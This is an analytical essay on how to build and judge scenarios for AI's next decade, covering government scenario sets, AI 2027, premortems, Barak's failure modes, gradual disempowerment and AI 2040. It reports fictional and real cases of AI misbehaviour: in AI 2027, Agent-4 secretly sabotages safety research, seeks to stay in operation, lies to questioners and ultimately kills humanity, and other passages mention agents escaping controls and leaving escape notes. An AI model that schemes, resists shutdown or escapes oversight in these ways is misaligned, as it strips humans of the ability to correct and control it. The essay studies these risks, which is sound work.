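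The office added Augmented Growth in 2026 partly to give a more balanced picture, but this scenario doesn't follow the rule very strictly. The future it describes is secure partly because allies, including the Five Eyes intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs, have agreed on safety standards. The government must also have decided to transform public services. The officials who wrote the scenarios seem to have found it hard to describe a good future without British policy.

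It makes sense to leave a government out of a set of scenarios meant for its own use. An author writing for the general public has less reason to do this, but should at least say whose decisions the scenarios take for granted.

### Other designs

The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors that could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign a treaty. Factors chosen this way are sometimes called *strategic parameters*. It then removed those that mainly work through the others or result from them. It removed job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how well AI can work alone. The British team instead gave jobs their own scale. Both choices make sense, since a government that pays unemployment benefits will want scenarios in which job losses vary, even if they mostly result from another factor.

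Nine yes-or-no factors remained, giving 512 (2⁹) combinations. The centre removed every combination in which the United States and China run an AI arms race but AI can't greatly speed up AI research. It reasoned that without this speed-up, governments wouldn't think enough was at stake to justify a race. That one judgement eliminated 128 combinations, a quarter of the total.

The centre also left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, a deletion that is harder to defend. It did so because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because it thought these futures unlikely. That may suit a warning to governments, but it would be a mistake in a set of good and bad outcomes, because it removes a hopeful future on the grounds that large-scale misuse doesn't happen in it.

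The centre sorted what was left into about ten stories, asked 20 outside experts to criticise the drafts, and ended up with the five scenarios and ten endings mentioned earlier. Each scenario has one beginning and two endings. For example, the scenario in which progress levels off can end in "A Bright Winter" or in "Decentralised Mayhem", where cyberattacks set AI development back. The team had assumed that rivalry in the arms race scenario would lead to war, but some of the feedback suggested a long stand-off instead, so the team wrote both endings. This design directs attention to the point where the paths separate, where a government might still be able to act.

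In "Five Worlds of AI", a 2023 blog post, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Scott Aaronson build five scenarios from branching questions. They first ask whether AI progress will fizzle out. If it does, the result is *AI-Fizzle*, and there are no further questions. If it doesn't, they ask whether civilisation will continue in a form we would recognise, and then whether the result is good or bad. A recognisable civilisation becomes *Futurama* if things go well and *AI-Dystopia* if they go badly. An unrecognisable one becomes *Singularia*, where benevolent superintelligent AI provides for everyone, or *Paperclipalypse*, where AI destroys humanity.

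Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations of answers. The tree has only five outcomes because it merges all four versions of a fizzle into one, much as the small example merged 7 and 8. The tree is easy to remember, and a reader can disagree with one question without rejecting the rest. But unlike Slow Burn, it can't show how a fizzle might turn out well for some people and badly for others.

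The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, varies only the speed of AI progress. In its four paths to 2030, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. This keeps the focus on the evidence about AI itself, but someone writing ten-year scenarios would still have to work out most of each outcome, because any of these speeds is compatible with many or few owners of AI and with high or low unemployment.

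Scenarios for businesses often use two uncertain factors. The usual procedure, as O'Reilly's *Scenario Planning for AI and the Jobless Future* explains, is to draw the two factors as crossing lines and describe the world in each of the four quarters. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) combines the pace of AI progress with the skills of the workforce. In its "Stalled Progress" scenario, AI still improves steadily, but workers lack the skills to make much use of it. Businesses automate because they can't find qualified staff, and skilled manual work gains in value, so a plumber, for example, might do well.

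*Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026), published by the Wharton School in November, is also for business leaders. It opens with recent events that point in different directions. In one, AI agents broke through their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Opening this way helps busy readers see why they need more than one scenario, but it can also make events from the past six months look more important than they will be in 2036.

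### Factors that move together

The Government Office for Science says that the factors behind a set of scenarios should be independent of one another, but its own evidence suggests that they are not. More capable AI tends to be less secure because safety work lags behind. It also tends to belong to fewer companies because it needs so much computing power, and it tends to make governments less cooperative.

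Take-Off follows all of these tendencies, with the highest score for capability and low scores for access, security and cooperation. If every scenario did this, the six factors would vary together and amount to a single uncertainty.

Planners can reply that this is why they check combinations for consistency, and that no interesting factors are completely independent. That is a fair reason to remove impossible pairs, but not pairs that are only unlikely. In the 2023 set, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" had a 5 for capability and a 4 for safety. The 2026 set has no similar scenario, so an official who wants to plan for very capable AI that stays under control has none to use.

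Authors can test whether two factors are distinct by trying to imagine a believable world for each of the four combinations of their extremes. If only two of the four are believable, the factors are probably the same one under two names. In the small example, the factors are whether AI can do office work and whether it actually does, and they pass because three of the four combinations are believable.

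### The middle scenario

Many readers who are given a low, a middle and a high scenario will take the middle one for a forecast. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model modest, substantial and extreme change in the economy by 2030. With modest change, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth. With extreme change, the economy grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

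They also surveyed American adults, and the median respondent's answers fit the middle scenario, in which GDP rises by 8% and cognitive employment falls by 4%. People's expectations are weak evidence of what AI will do to the economy, and the answers varied widely, even though the match makes the middle scenario look even more like a forecast.

The British set has a similar problem, because it sorts its scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off, and "continues" sounds like the default. The set also contains the best answer to this problem, which is to include two scenarios that share the middle speed but lead to very different lives for office workers. A reader who is sure that progress will continue still doesn't know which of the two to expect. Using an even number of scenarios doesn't fully solve the problem, because one of them can still sound like the default. For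 example, one of the OECD's four paths is called "continues".

The British office and the Centre for Future Generations both say their scenarios are not predictions, and neither attaches probabilities to them. That is honest, but readers will often supply their own probabilities.

### Good and bad in the factors themselves

If an author chooses "AI regulation works" and "AI regulation fails" as the two values of a factor, the good scenario will be good because the author assumed so, and a minister who reads it will learn nothing about how to make regulation work. "Five Worlds of AI" makes this assumption openly, since its last question is whether the outcome is good. This is harmless in a classification, but a plan needs to explain what separates a good outcome such as Futurama from a bad one such as AI-Dystopia.

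The British scales for security and cooperation also have one end that almost everyone would prefer. Augmented Growth gets a 5 on both, so some of its success is assumed from the start. In the story, earlier accidents and misuse frightened governments and companies into making AI safer. An author could use that cause as the factor instead, and vary whether a serious AI accident happens before 2029. It isn't obvious which is better, because an accident could lead to useful rules, a panic or a cover-up. The author would have to work out what happens next.

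Other scales have no obvious good end, so it is a mistake to add up the scores or to treat a high one as a success. The written description of the Slow Burn chart calls the scenario "weak in Capability, Adoption and especially Displacement", which wrongly treats low job losses as a failure.

The office leaves the final judgement to its readers, asking officials which scenario is best for the UK or for their own objective, and how people elsewhere in the world might see it. An official in Washington, for example, might well prefer Transformation Economy to Augmented Growth.

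### Surprises outside every factor

Some events don't fit on any of the scales. The Centre for Future Generations considered, but left out of its final nine factors, the possibility that at least half of Americans come to see AI systems as conscious. If that happened, many voters might oppose shutting down a dangerous system because they would see that as killing someone. A set of scenarios that scores only whether engineers *can* switch AI off would leave out this opposition.

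Adding a factor for every possible surprise isn't practical, because ten more yes-or-no factors would multiply the number of combinations by 1,024. Planners usually keep the set small and test it with shocks instead. The British guidance suggests three kinds of shock: a policy fails when people expected it to work, a trend stops when people expected it to continue, or something happens that nobody expected. One of its examples is a pleasant surprise in which the whole world supports common safety standards.

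Shocks can also move the world from one scenario to another. In Slow Burn, developers keep looking for a new design that would overcome AI's limits, and the office warns that institutions could be unprepared for a sudden breakthrough. If it came in 2033, a country that had spent years preparing for slow progress would have three years, until the end of 2036, to deal with a scenario closer to Take-Off.

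## Writing a decade that goes badly

An author who has chosen a combination of factors, such as very capable AI in the hands of four companies, still has to explain how the world gets there from December 2026. The author can work forwards from today, asking at each step what is most likely to happen next, or backwards from the disaster, asking what caused it.

### Forwards: AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is the best-known account of a bad decade written in chronological order. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and continued until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

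The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which uses each AI system to help build the next one. The story expresses this help as a multiplier. With a multiplier of 10, the company improves its algorithms as much in one month as it would have in ten months without AI.

| Date in the story | System | Ability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well if someone manages it closely | 1.5 |
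| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches top experts at running AI experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any human, and faster | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Does most of the company's research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Each copy does AI research better than any human | 50 |

Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from extra computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. Making algorithmic progress 10 times as fast therefore makes overall progress (10 + 1) / 2, or 5.5, times as fast. That is still enough to produce superintelligence by December 2027 if nobody slows down.

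The disaster has causes besides speed. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and from then on any American pause could give China the lead. OpenBrain's training also rewards work that looks good, because the company can check honesty only in a few narrow areas. Agent-4 ends up with goals of its own, such as continuing its research and staying in operation. Agent-3 is supposed to supervise it but can't follow its reasoning.

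Researchers become suspicious of Agent-4 when copies with random noise added get better at some safety research. Noise should make a system worse, so the improvement suggests that the normal copies had been secretly sabotaging the research. In October, someone leaks a memo about this to the press. The government and the company set up a joint committee, which has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while China's project is two months behind.

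In the "race" ending, the company carries on. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and the government lets the new system direct the building of a robot workforce. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess. Engineers cut off the shared memory that let copies of Agent-4 coordinate, then question the copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker system that reasons in plain English. To protect its lead, the company takes over most of its American rivals' computing power, raising its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. Humans stay in control, but that control belongs to a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials.

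On the Effective Altruism Forum, Rodriguez and Cox summarize the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Both are bad under a criterion with a veto on concentrated power.

In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the slowdown ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. They also had to depart from their method. They had written the first ending without aiming for a particular outcome, but this time they knew where they had to finish, which makes convenient steps tempting. (They don't recommend the slowdown path, and their team later published the path it does want as *AI 2040: Plan A*.) An author who has the same trouble can check whether the story branches too late. If few paths after October 2027 lead to a good outcome, the choices that mattered came earlier, such as OpenBrain's decision to keep its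 best systems secret.

Readers also tend to misunderstand the dates. The authors chose roughly their *mode*, the single most likely year, but their medians were later. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of AGI arriving is 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative chance passes 50%. This difference matters when grading the story against events, as its authors have begun to do.

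A forward story also depends heavily on where it starts. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes one starting condition of the original, in which OpenBrain dominates the American industry. By early 2026 several companies were competing for the lead, so the new version gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only a month behind. A company with a one-month lead would lose it by stopping for five weeks to investigate a suspicious result. An author can change one fact like this to test whether the ending changes too.

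### Backwards: the premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein described the *premortem* in a 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. Before a project begins, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has already failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading them out. Klein wanted to make it safe for people to criticise a plan that their colleagues liked.

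Klein supported the method with *Back to the Future*, a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington of "prospective hindsight", which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. According to Klein, the study found that this made people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. *Back to the Future* supports a narrower claim, though many management books repeat the 30% figure.

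In its first experiment, the researchers set events in either the past or the future and presented them as either certain or uncertain. Whether people looked forwards or backwards made little difference, but certainty made a large difference. People gave longer explanations of events they took to be certain, and more of their reasons were specific incidents, though this doesn't necessarily make the explanations correct.

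Klein later tested the premortem with Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins. In their 2010 experiment, 178 people evaluated a plan for a flu epidemic using different methods. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who used other methods, such as listing its faults. That loss of confidence helps an overconfident team, but it might also put people off a good plan.

The 1989 study suggests that an author writing about AI will get more specific answers by describing a failure as if it had already happened and asking why. Instead of "How might hospitals come to depend on AI?", the author could write: *It is December 2036. Last month a court ordered a hospital group to switch off its AI, and the group could not do it. Why not?* A nurse might answer that everyone who knew the old procedures had retired. A buyer might say that the contract let the supplier charge a very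 high price for a backup, and an engineer that every drill took place on a quiet Sunday. Each answer suggests something hospitals could check before 2036.

A premortem produces plenty of causes but doesn't put them in order or show that they could occur together. Writing forwards works well as the next step because it tests whether those causes fit into one history. A premortem also can't show how likely the failure is, because everybody began by assuming it.

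### Five ways for it to go badly

Boaz Barak's July 2026 essay, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, is a premortem for the whole transition to AGI. His answers fall into five groups, which can overlap.

**Misuse.** Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the long run. A small hospital can't afford people to watch its network all night, but it could afford an AI system. Attackers may adopt AI sooner, though, so the first few years could be bad. He is less sure about biological weapons. He thinks AI models that refuse to help will only delay the threat, because openly available models keep improving. He wants governments to use that time to work on early virus detection, faster vaccines and checks on synthetic DNA orders.

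**Loss of control.** He finds AI 2027 more realistic than the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which an AI called Sable escapes and releases a virus so that desperate people will give it computing power. But he thinks even AI 2027 has become less likely, because today's systems fail in what he calls a "bounded" way. A system may cheat at its task, but it doesn't pretend to do the task while pursuing an unrelated plan. If that is right, one copy of a system can monitor another without the two conspiring.

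That reassurance has limits. An AI told to maximise a company's profits could deceive its owners *because* it was pursuing that task, since more power would help. The OpenAI agent that reportedly left escape notes for its successors also looks uncomfortably like cooperation between copies. Barak himself doesn't rule out scheming in more capable systems. He also worries about AI systems building their successors, because he expects their faults either to grow or to shrink with each generation. If the number of faults grew by 10% each generation, the tenth successor would have 2.6 times as many as the first system, and if it shrank by 10%, about a third as many.

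**Concentration of power.** Barak worries more about a government that uses AI to escape accountability to voters than about a permanent underclass whose labour is worthless, which many people fear. He thinks such an underclass can't last while voters can still remove governments. Tax officials can leak documents or resign if a president orders them to go after his opponents, but AI systems might comply.

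One remedy would be to build AI that refuses such orders. Barak doubts this would work, partly because an AI inside a classified facility can't read the news or talk to a neighbour, so it may lack information about what its work is for. He also doesn't want machines to decide when to leak secrets. He would rather give courts, legislators and journalists powerful AI of their own. An AI monitor could read far more secret files than any human inspector, and its operators could erase its memory afterwards.

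In a **geopolitical shift towards authoritarianism**, AI lets China or another authoritarian state dominate the democracies. Barak notes that China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and that its public is much more positive about AI. How an author describes this outcome depends on where they live. Barak focuses on the United States because he lives there, while an author in Brazil might worry about domination by either China or the United States.

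**The "hot mess".** Barak thinks the transition will more likely than not go well. If it goes badly, he guesses that no single cause will explain it. He compares this to the First World War, which none of the countries involved intended to turn into four years of global fighting.

### From job losses to a first strike

Barak gives a rough example of a hot mess. The events and most of the reasons below are his, and the last column adds ways the chain might break.

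| | Event | Why it happens | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many people lose their jobs and blame AI | Employers cut staff, whether or not AI is the real reason | Employers adopt AI slowly |
| 2 | Companies build fewer data centres, and computing power runs short | Public opinion turns against AI | Politicians compensate the unemployed early |
| 3 | AI companies serve mainly their most lucrative customers | They don't have enough computing power for everyone | Chips become much more efficient |
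| 4 | Terrorists use AI in a serious attack | No earlier event causes this | Police or software defences stop it |
| 5 | The US government bars all new models from general release | It panics, and it wants the computing power for itself | Congress restricts only a few dangerous uses |
| 6 | The strongest models work in secret on AI research and national security | These are the only uses left | Outside inspectors report on them |
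| 7 | China stops sharing its models and starts a secret programme | It hears rumours, and an American model has acted in the outside world without authority | The two governments explain incidents to each other |
| 8 | One side strikes first | It believes its AI and robots give it an advantage that won't last | The other side could still retaliate with nuclear weapons |

An ordinary politician or executive could have defended most of the decisions in this story when they were made. Apart from the terrorists, nobody is especially wicked, and no AI plans a takeover. This makes the story more useful to a government than the race ending of AI 2027, because officials can recognise their own likely mistakes in it.

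The table also makes the weak points easier to find. None of the earlier events causes the attack, and without it the story might stop at an unpopular industry with a shortage of chips. The step from the seventh event to the eighth is also doubtful, since the United States and the Soviet Union spent four decades in similar fear without either launching a first strike. Barak's partial answer is that nuclear powers might fear AI will make defences so good that their weapons become useless, which would give them a reason to act early.

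Even a believable event can lead somewhere else. In a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, money for huge data centres also becomes harder to find. But there Europe uses the pause to catch up, major incidents stay rare, and countries begin to agree on a voluntary framework for biosecurity. Authors should try at least one alternative for each link, especially where the next event feels obvious. (A long chain is also unlikely as a whole, even when every link is plausible.)

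### Failures that nobody notices

Unlike the race ending, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a failure with no particular date on which humanity loses. Like Forethought, they warn about governments that no longer need human labour, but they extend the argument to companies, which need workers and customers, and to culture, because songs and ideas spread only if humans pass them on. If AI takes over these roles, the institutions may carry on without serving people very well, even if no AI system plots against anyone.

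Suppose a country collects 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages in 2026 and 15% in 2036, with AI companies paying most of the difference. In 2026 the finance minister has to worry if workers are too ill or angry to work, but by 2036 the minister has more reason to worry about keeping the AI companies happy. The companies ask for cheaper electricity and weaker rules, and the AI systems that write most of the news present these requests as sensible. A company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that didn't. Each change is small and reasonable, and voters find it harder to object each year because they have less to bargain with.

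Barak expects elections to make the government respond if AI makes most voters poorer, whichever party is in power. Kulveit and his colleagues would reply that people have the vote partly because they matter economically and militarily, so voting may weaken as they come to matter less. Oil states offer some evidence for both sides. Several governments that depend on oil revenue pay little attention to their citizens, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. That suggests a country's politics in the years before the money arrives matter a great deal.

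Gradual failure is hard to capture in a ten-year outcome because it may be only half complete in 2036. Incomes could still be rising and elections still happening on time. A milestone such as the share of tax revenue that comes from wages would show a judge the direction as well as the final state.

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, also puts slow social breakdown above the more spectacular disasters. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* carries his list of five scenarios, which runs roughly from least to most probable:

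1. A superintelligence kills everyone in some way that humans can't imagine.
2. An AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips.
3. An AI makes and releases a biological weapon.
4. AI starts a nuclear war, perhaps by giving an army false intelligence.
5. Humans destroy themselves after AI has taken their jobs, spread misinformation, split their politics and replaced their relationships.

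Walsh gives reasons to doubt most of these. The paperclip AI would need planning permission, and protesters would block its bulldozers. A new virus would struggle to kill everyone because viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly. But smallpox spread easily and killed about 30% of the people who caught it, and someone designing a virus would try to make it both contagious and deadly. The planning permission argument works best against an AI that acts alone and in the open. In AI 2027, the government wants the robot factories and removes the rules itself.

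He also says the list runs from vaguest to most precise, which is harder to accept because "Society might easily break" is much vaguer than a released virus. His fifth scenario may seem most likely partly because it covers so many kinds of breakdown, and the same is true of Barak's hot mess. The two computer scientists independently favour the messy option, but neither offers a calculation.

### When the remedy causes another failure

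Barak describes the main conflict between remedies as *control* (limiting who can use or study powerful AI) versus *distribution* (spreading it widely).

| Measure | Failure it could help prevent | Failure it could make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Only the government and a few companies may use the strongest models | Terrorists use AI in an attack | A small group takes power |
| Anyone may download the strongest models | A small group takes power | Terrorists use AI in an attack |
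| Companies stop training new models but go on selling old ones | Humans lose control of a new system | Companies race for customers before the pause ends |
| AI systems may refuse or report orders they consider corrupt | A government uses AI against its opponents | AI systems overrule legitimate governments |

Both sample stories include this problem. In Barak's chain, the ban on new models, a response to terrorism, helps start the secret race with China. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, concentrating computing power in one company protects the time needed to make AI safe but also leaves a small committee in charge of the world.

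Some measures avoid the conflict. Better methods for making AI reliable would help against nearly every failure on Barak's list, and so would secure software and faster vaccines. For the rest, he favours narrow restrictions that address specific, measurable risks. An author can test a proposed remedy by adding it to each bad scenario and rewriting what follows. An author who adds it only to the scenario it is meant to prevent will miss its drawbacks.

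### Why write a specific disaster?

Any particular disaster story is easy to refute. A critic can point out that a laboratory would have noticed an order for viral DNA, or that a general would have checked a false report. The author can answer that the story was only an example, and that the AI would have found another way. People who take that view often compare AI to a chess grandmaster, because a beginner can be sure of losing to one without being able to predict any of the moves.

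In the general argument that AI Impacts sets out, AI systems become powerful, have different goals from humans, and so bring about a future that humans would not choose. This could happen quickly or slowly and by many routes, so disproving one route removes only a small part of the risk. But an argument that survives every such refutation is also hard to test, which is why Walsh finds it annoying.

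In Scientific American, a RAND scientist describes a team's attempt to determine whether AI could cause human extinction. The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. For example, a virus that killed 99.99% of 8.2 billion people would still leave 820,000 alive. But the team could not rule out extinction, and an AI that intended to kill everyone could keep looking for survivors. The exercise at least produced a list of what an AI would have to be able to do to cause extinction, which is more specific than saying "it would find a way".

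*AI 2027* also uses the chess comparison when its story reaches systems smarter than any human, but it continues the story anyway. It argues that the project would have lost much of its value if it had simply said that the AI would find a way to win, because being specific revealed questions that had been missed. Specific predictions also let other people check later who was right.

Both sides have a point, and writing several stories is a good way to take both seriously. If a critic refutes five stories for unrelated reasons, a sixth might still work, but a single fact that refutes all five is important. For instance, Sable, the paperclip AI and the AI in the race ending all need machines that can keep power stations and factories running without people. If the world clearly lacked such machines in 2036, all three stories would be much less plausible, at least until then, but the hot mess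 would still be possible.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think most of these chains would break early. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. Factory owners needed many years to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and more slowly where mistakes can kill.

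Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power. A hospital won't let an AI prescribe drugs just because it did well in an exam. It will start the AI on something minor and extend its authority if it makes few errors. An AI with dangerous habits would probably reveal them while it could still do little harm. On this view, AI 2027 is wrong to show people handing so much to Agent-4 and its successor so quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor still worry about inequality and concentrated power. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can have AI, which puts them nearer to Barak's distribution side.

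Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes sceptics who expect two kinds of bottleneck to stretch the change over decades. Shortages of things like computing power would slow AI research, while regulations and the time needed to build factories would slow the use of AI in the economy. The reply to the research bottleneck is that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips. The economic bottleneck matters less to the early part of AI 2027 than it might seem, because nearly everything up to October 2027 happens inside one company, OpenBrain, which doesn't have to wait for hospitals or tax offices to adopt its systems.

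The main question is therefore whether an AI company can get far ahead while the rest of the economy changes slowly. In February 2026, OpenAI said that a model had been instrumental in its own creation, which is some evidence that this can happen, though OpenAI was also selling the model. The cautious hospital is also less typical than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. A company that fears a rival two months behind it has a strong reason to give an AI more authority before it has finished checking for errors.

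The normal technology view is a stronger objection to stories that need AI throughout society, including gradual disempowerment and Barak's chain. Often it implies only that the same events would happen later. Suppose the job losses begin in 2028 and the eight events come a year apart, so that the first strike comes in 2035. If they come two years apart, the strike comes in 2042. In that slower case, a judge in December 2036 would find high unemployment, a terrorist attack two years earlier and a new ban on releasing the strongest models, and would have to decide whether this already counted as a bad outcome or was only the first half of one.

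## Writing a decade that goes well

A decade goes well only if many things go right together, because one serious failure is enough to make it bad. Suppose a good 2036 depends on eight conditions, such as a treaty that holds, honest inspectors and hospitals that keep their old skills. If each condition independently has an 80% chance of being met, the chance that all eight are met is about 17%.

An author can improve those odds by writing repairs into the story. If people fix half the failures in time to prevent lasting harm, each thing has a 90% chance of working out, and the chance that all eight do rises to 43%. A decade in which parliament replaces the first team of inspectors for taking bribes is therefore more believable than one in which nothing goes wrong.

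Hopeful authors also tend to slip from describing events to recommending them. "In 2030 governments agree to test every new model" could be something the author expects or wants. Zvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports that the AI researcher Richard Ngo criticized *AI 2040: Plan A*, a hopeful scenario he had helped to improve, for "selective optimism", because readers couldn't tell which events were goals and which were there for realism. One remedy is to label each event as a decision the author recommends or a consequence the author predicts.

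### A list of achievements

"Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei's essay of October 2024, is mostly a list of what AI could achieve. It starts from "powerful AI", which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. Amodei calls this a country of geniuses in a data centre. Within five to ten years of its arrival, he thinks, people could:

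- prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases
- cut cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more
- prevent Alzheimer's and cure most mental illness
- double the human lifespan, to about 150 years
- raise growth in poor countries to 20% a year, which he calls a dream scenario

Dario Amodei argues in "Machines of Loving Grace" that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, account for much of the progress in biology. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

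He doesn't expect it to go much faster, because progress depends on more than intelligence. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, some data doesn't exist yet, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Legislation and habits slow progress, and nobody can get around the laws of physics. He is much less confident about politics than about medicine, since he sees no built-in reason why AI would advance democracy or peace. He wants a coalition of democracies to secure a clear lead in AI and then offer other countries a share of the benefits.

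The deadline for Amodei's list depends on when powerful AI arrives. If that happens at the end of 2028, the deadline falls between 2033 and 2038, so a judge in December 2036 could not yet say that he was wrong.

A list like this is easy to discuss because people can agree that they want 95% less cancer without agreeing on a treaty with China. Amodei gives reasons why each achievement is possible, but he doesn't describe a sequence of events that would lead to it, so a minister would learn little from the essay about what to do in 2027.

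### A path: AI 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, consists almost entirely of a sequence of events. Thomas Larsen led its six authors, who include Daniel Kokotajlo. The project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but governments delay it until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some passages, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that, by design, the United States makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would and try to thwart the United States when they would benefit.

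Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, gives a year-by-year outline:

| Year | Events in the story |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes an AI transparency law that changes little |
| 2028 | AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States proposes a deal and China accepts; all new training stops |
| 2030 | Research resumes, in public and under shared rules |
| 2032 | The economy grows by about 50% in a year |
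| 2033 | A "citizen's dividend" shares the proceeds |
| 2034 | The United States and China can each put the other's new data centres out of action |
| 2035 | AI matches the top human experts in every field, and countries stop making it more capable |
| 2038 | Alignment has become a science |
| 2040 | Humans start to hand over control, and AI moves carefully towards superintelligence |

China agrees in 2029 because it is losing the race and fears what the United States would do with superintelligence. It also has the same worries about lost jobs and rogue AI. Neither government trusts the other, so they regulate the chips that AI runs on, which are hard to hide.

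Companies declare their chips if they have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100s, worth about $100 million. Inspectors from each country visit the other's data centres and install devices that can detect whether a centre is running existing models or training new ones. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the computing power used for AI. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

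One per cent is a lot of computing power. Hamamoto's figures put the world total at the equivalent of about 280 million H100s, so 1% would be 2.8 million. Alexander, who puts the hidden share at 1.5%, says the team calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. So the pause can't safely go on forever, even if both countries keep to it in public.

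When research resumes in 2030, it follows four principles. Countries slow down whenever they need time to make AI safe. Companies publish almost everything about how they train their models but keep conversations with customers private. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Finally, progress has to be reversible, so governments steer companies towards using more chips instead of better algorithms, because they can shut down data centres but can't withdraw an algorithm once people know how it works.

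Reversibility is also why the two countries build their new data centres where the rival can reach them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. The centres would make any later race much faster, so if the deal collapses, the United States and Canada move to seize the Chinese centres, and China destroys them first. The same happens in reverse in Mongolia. The team calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Zvi quotes one reader who can't see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres just because their country is a soft target. More seriously, *A short summary of AI 2040* notes that Larsen himself thinks building so many centres is wise only if the destruction would work reliably.

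Publishing research is meant to spread power as well as improve safety. If outsiders can see how a company trains its AI, it is harder for the company to build in a secret loyalty to its chief executive. The models stay private, because terrorists could strip out their safeguards. The plan is nearly the opposite of Amodei's coalition, since it intends Chinese companies to catch up. A critic in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* points out that the two governments could begin with Plan A and drift into a more authoritarian version. A member of the team agrees but replies that the same objection applies to the other plans.

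From 2035, the AI systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Systems from rival companies watch one another, and paid testers try to break the security. By about 2040, people trust the AI enough to give it what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. Presidents still make policy, but an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles and can refuse to launch them.

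Someone judging the story in December 2036 would see only the pause, with humans in charge and most options still open, which looks a lot like viatopia. But Hamamoto reports that the 2040 handover eventually goes so far that humans could no longer shut everything down, a point of no return they pass on purpose. A person who rules out any outcome in which humans lose control could call the same story good in 2036 and bad in the 2040s.

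The team also doesn't think success is likely. Rodriguez and Cox report the team's estimate that something like Plan A has a 5–20% chance of happening, and Hamamoto gives 3–15%. Kokotajlo adds that even if that happened, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### Do the numbers agree?

Rodriguez and Cox describe economic growth as "roughly doubling every year", meaning that the economy itself doubles. Ten doublings would make it 1,024 times as large. But a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which world output grows "roughly 200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s. Read literally, that would multiply output by a 1 followed by 200 zeros. The reader suspected a typo, and the footnote's next sentence, in which average wealth also rises about 200-fold, confirms it.

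A 200-fold increase is still far below the 1,024-fold increase that ten annual doublings would produce. It works out to average growth of 70% a year, not 100%. The figures fit if growth starts slowly and "doubling every year" describes only the later part of the decade. In the story, countries agree to cap growth at one doubling a year. Suppose the economy grows by 5% in 2030 and 15% in 2031 (both invented figures), then by Hamamoto's 50% in 2032 and by 85% in 2033, a rate that Rodriguez and Cox report for 2032–33. If it then doubles in each of the remaining six years, the total increase is 1.05 × 1.15 × 1.5 × 1.85 × 64, or about 214-fold.

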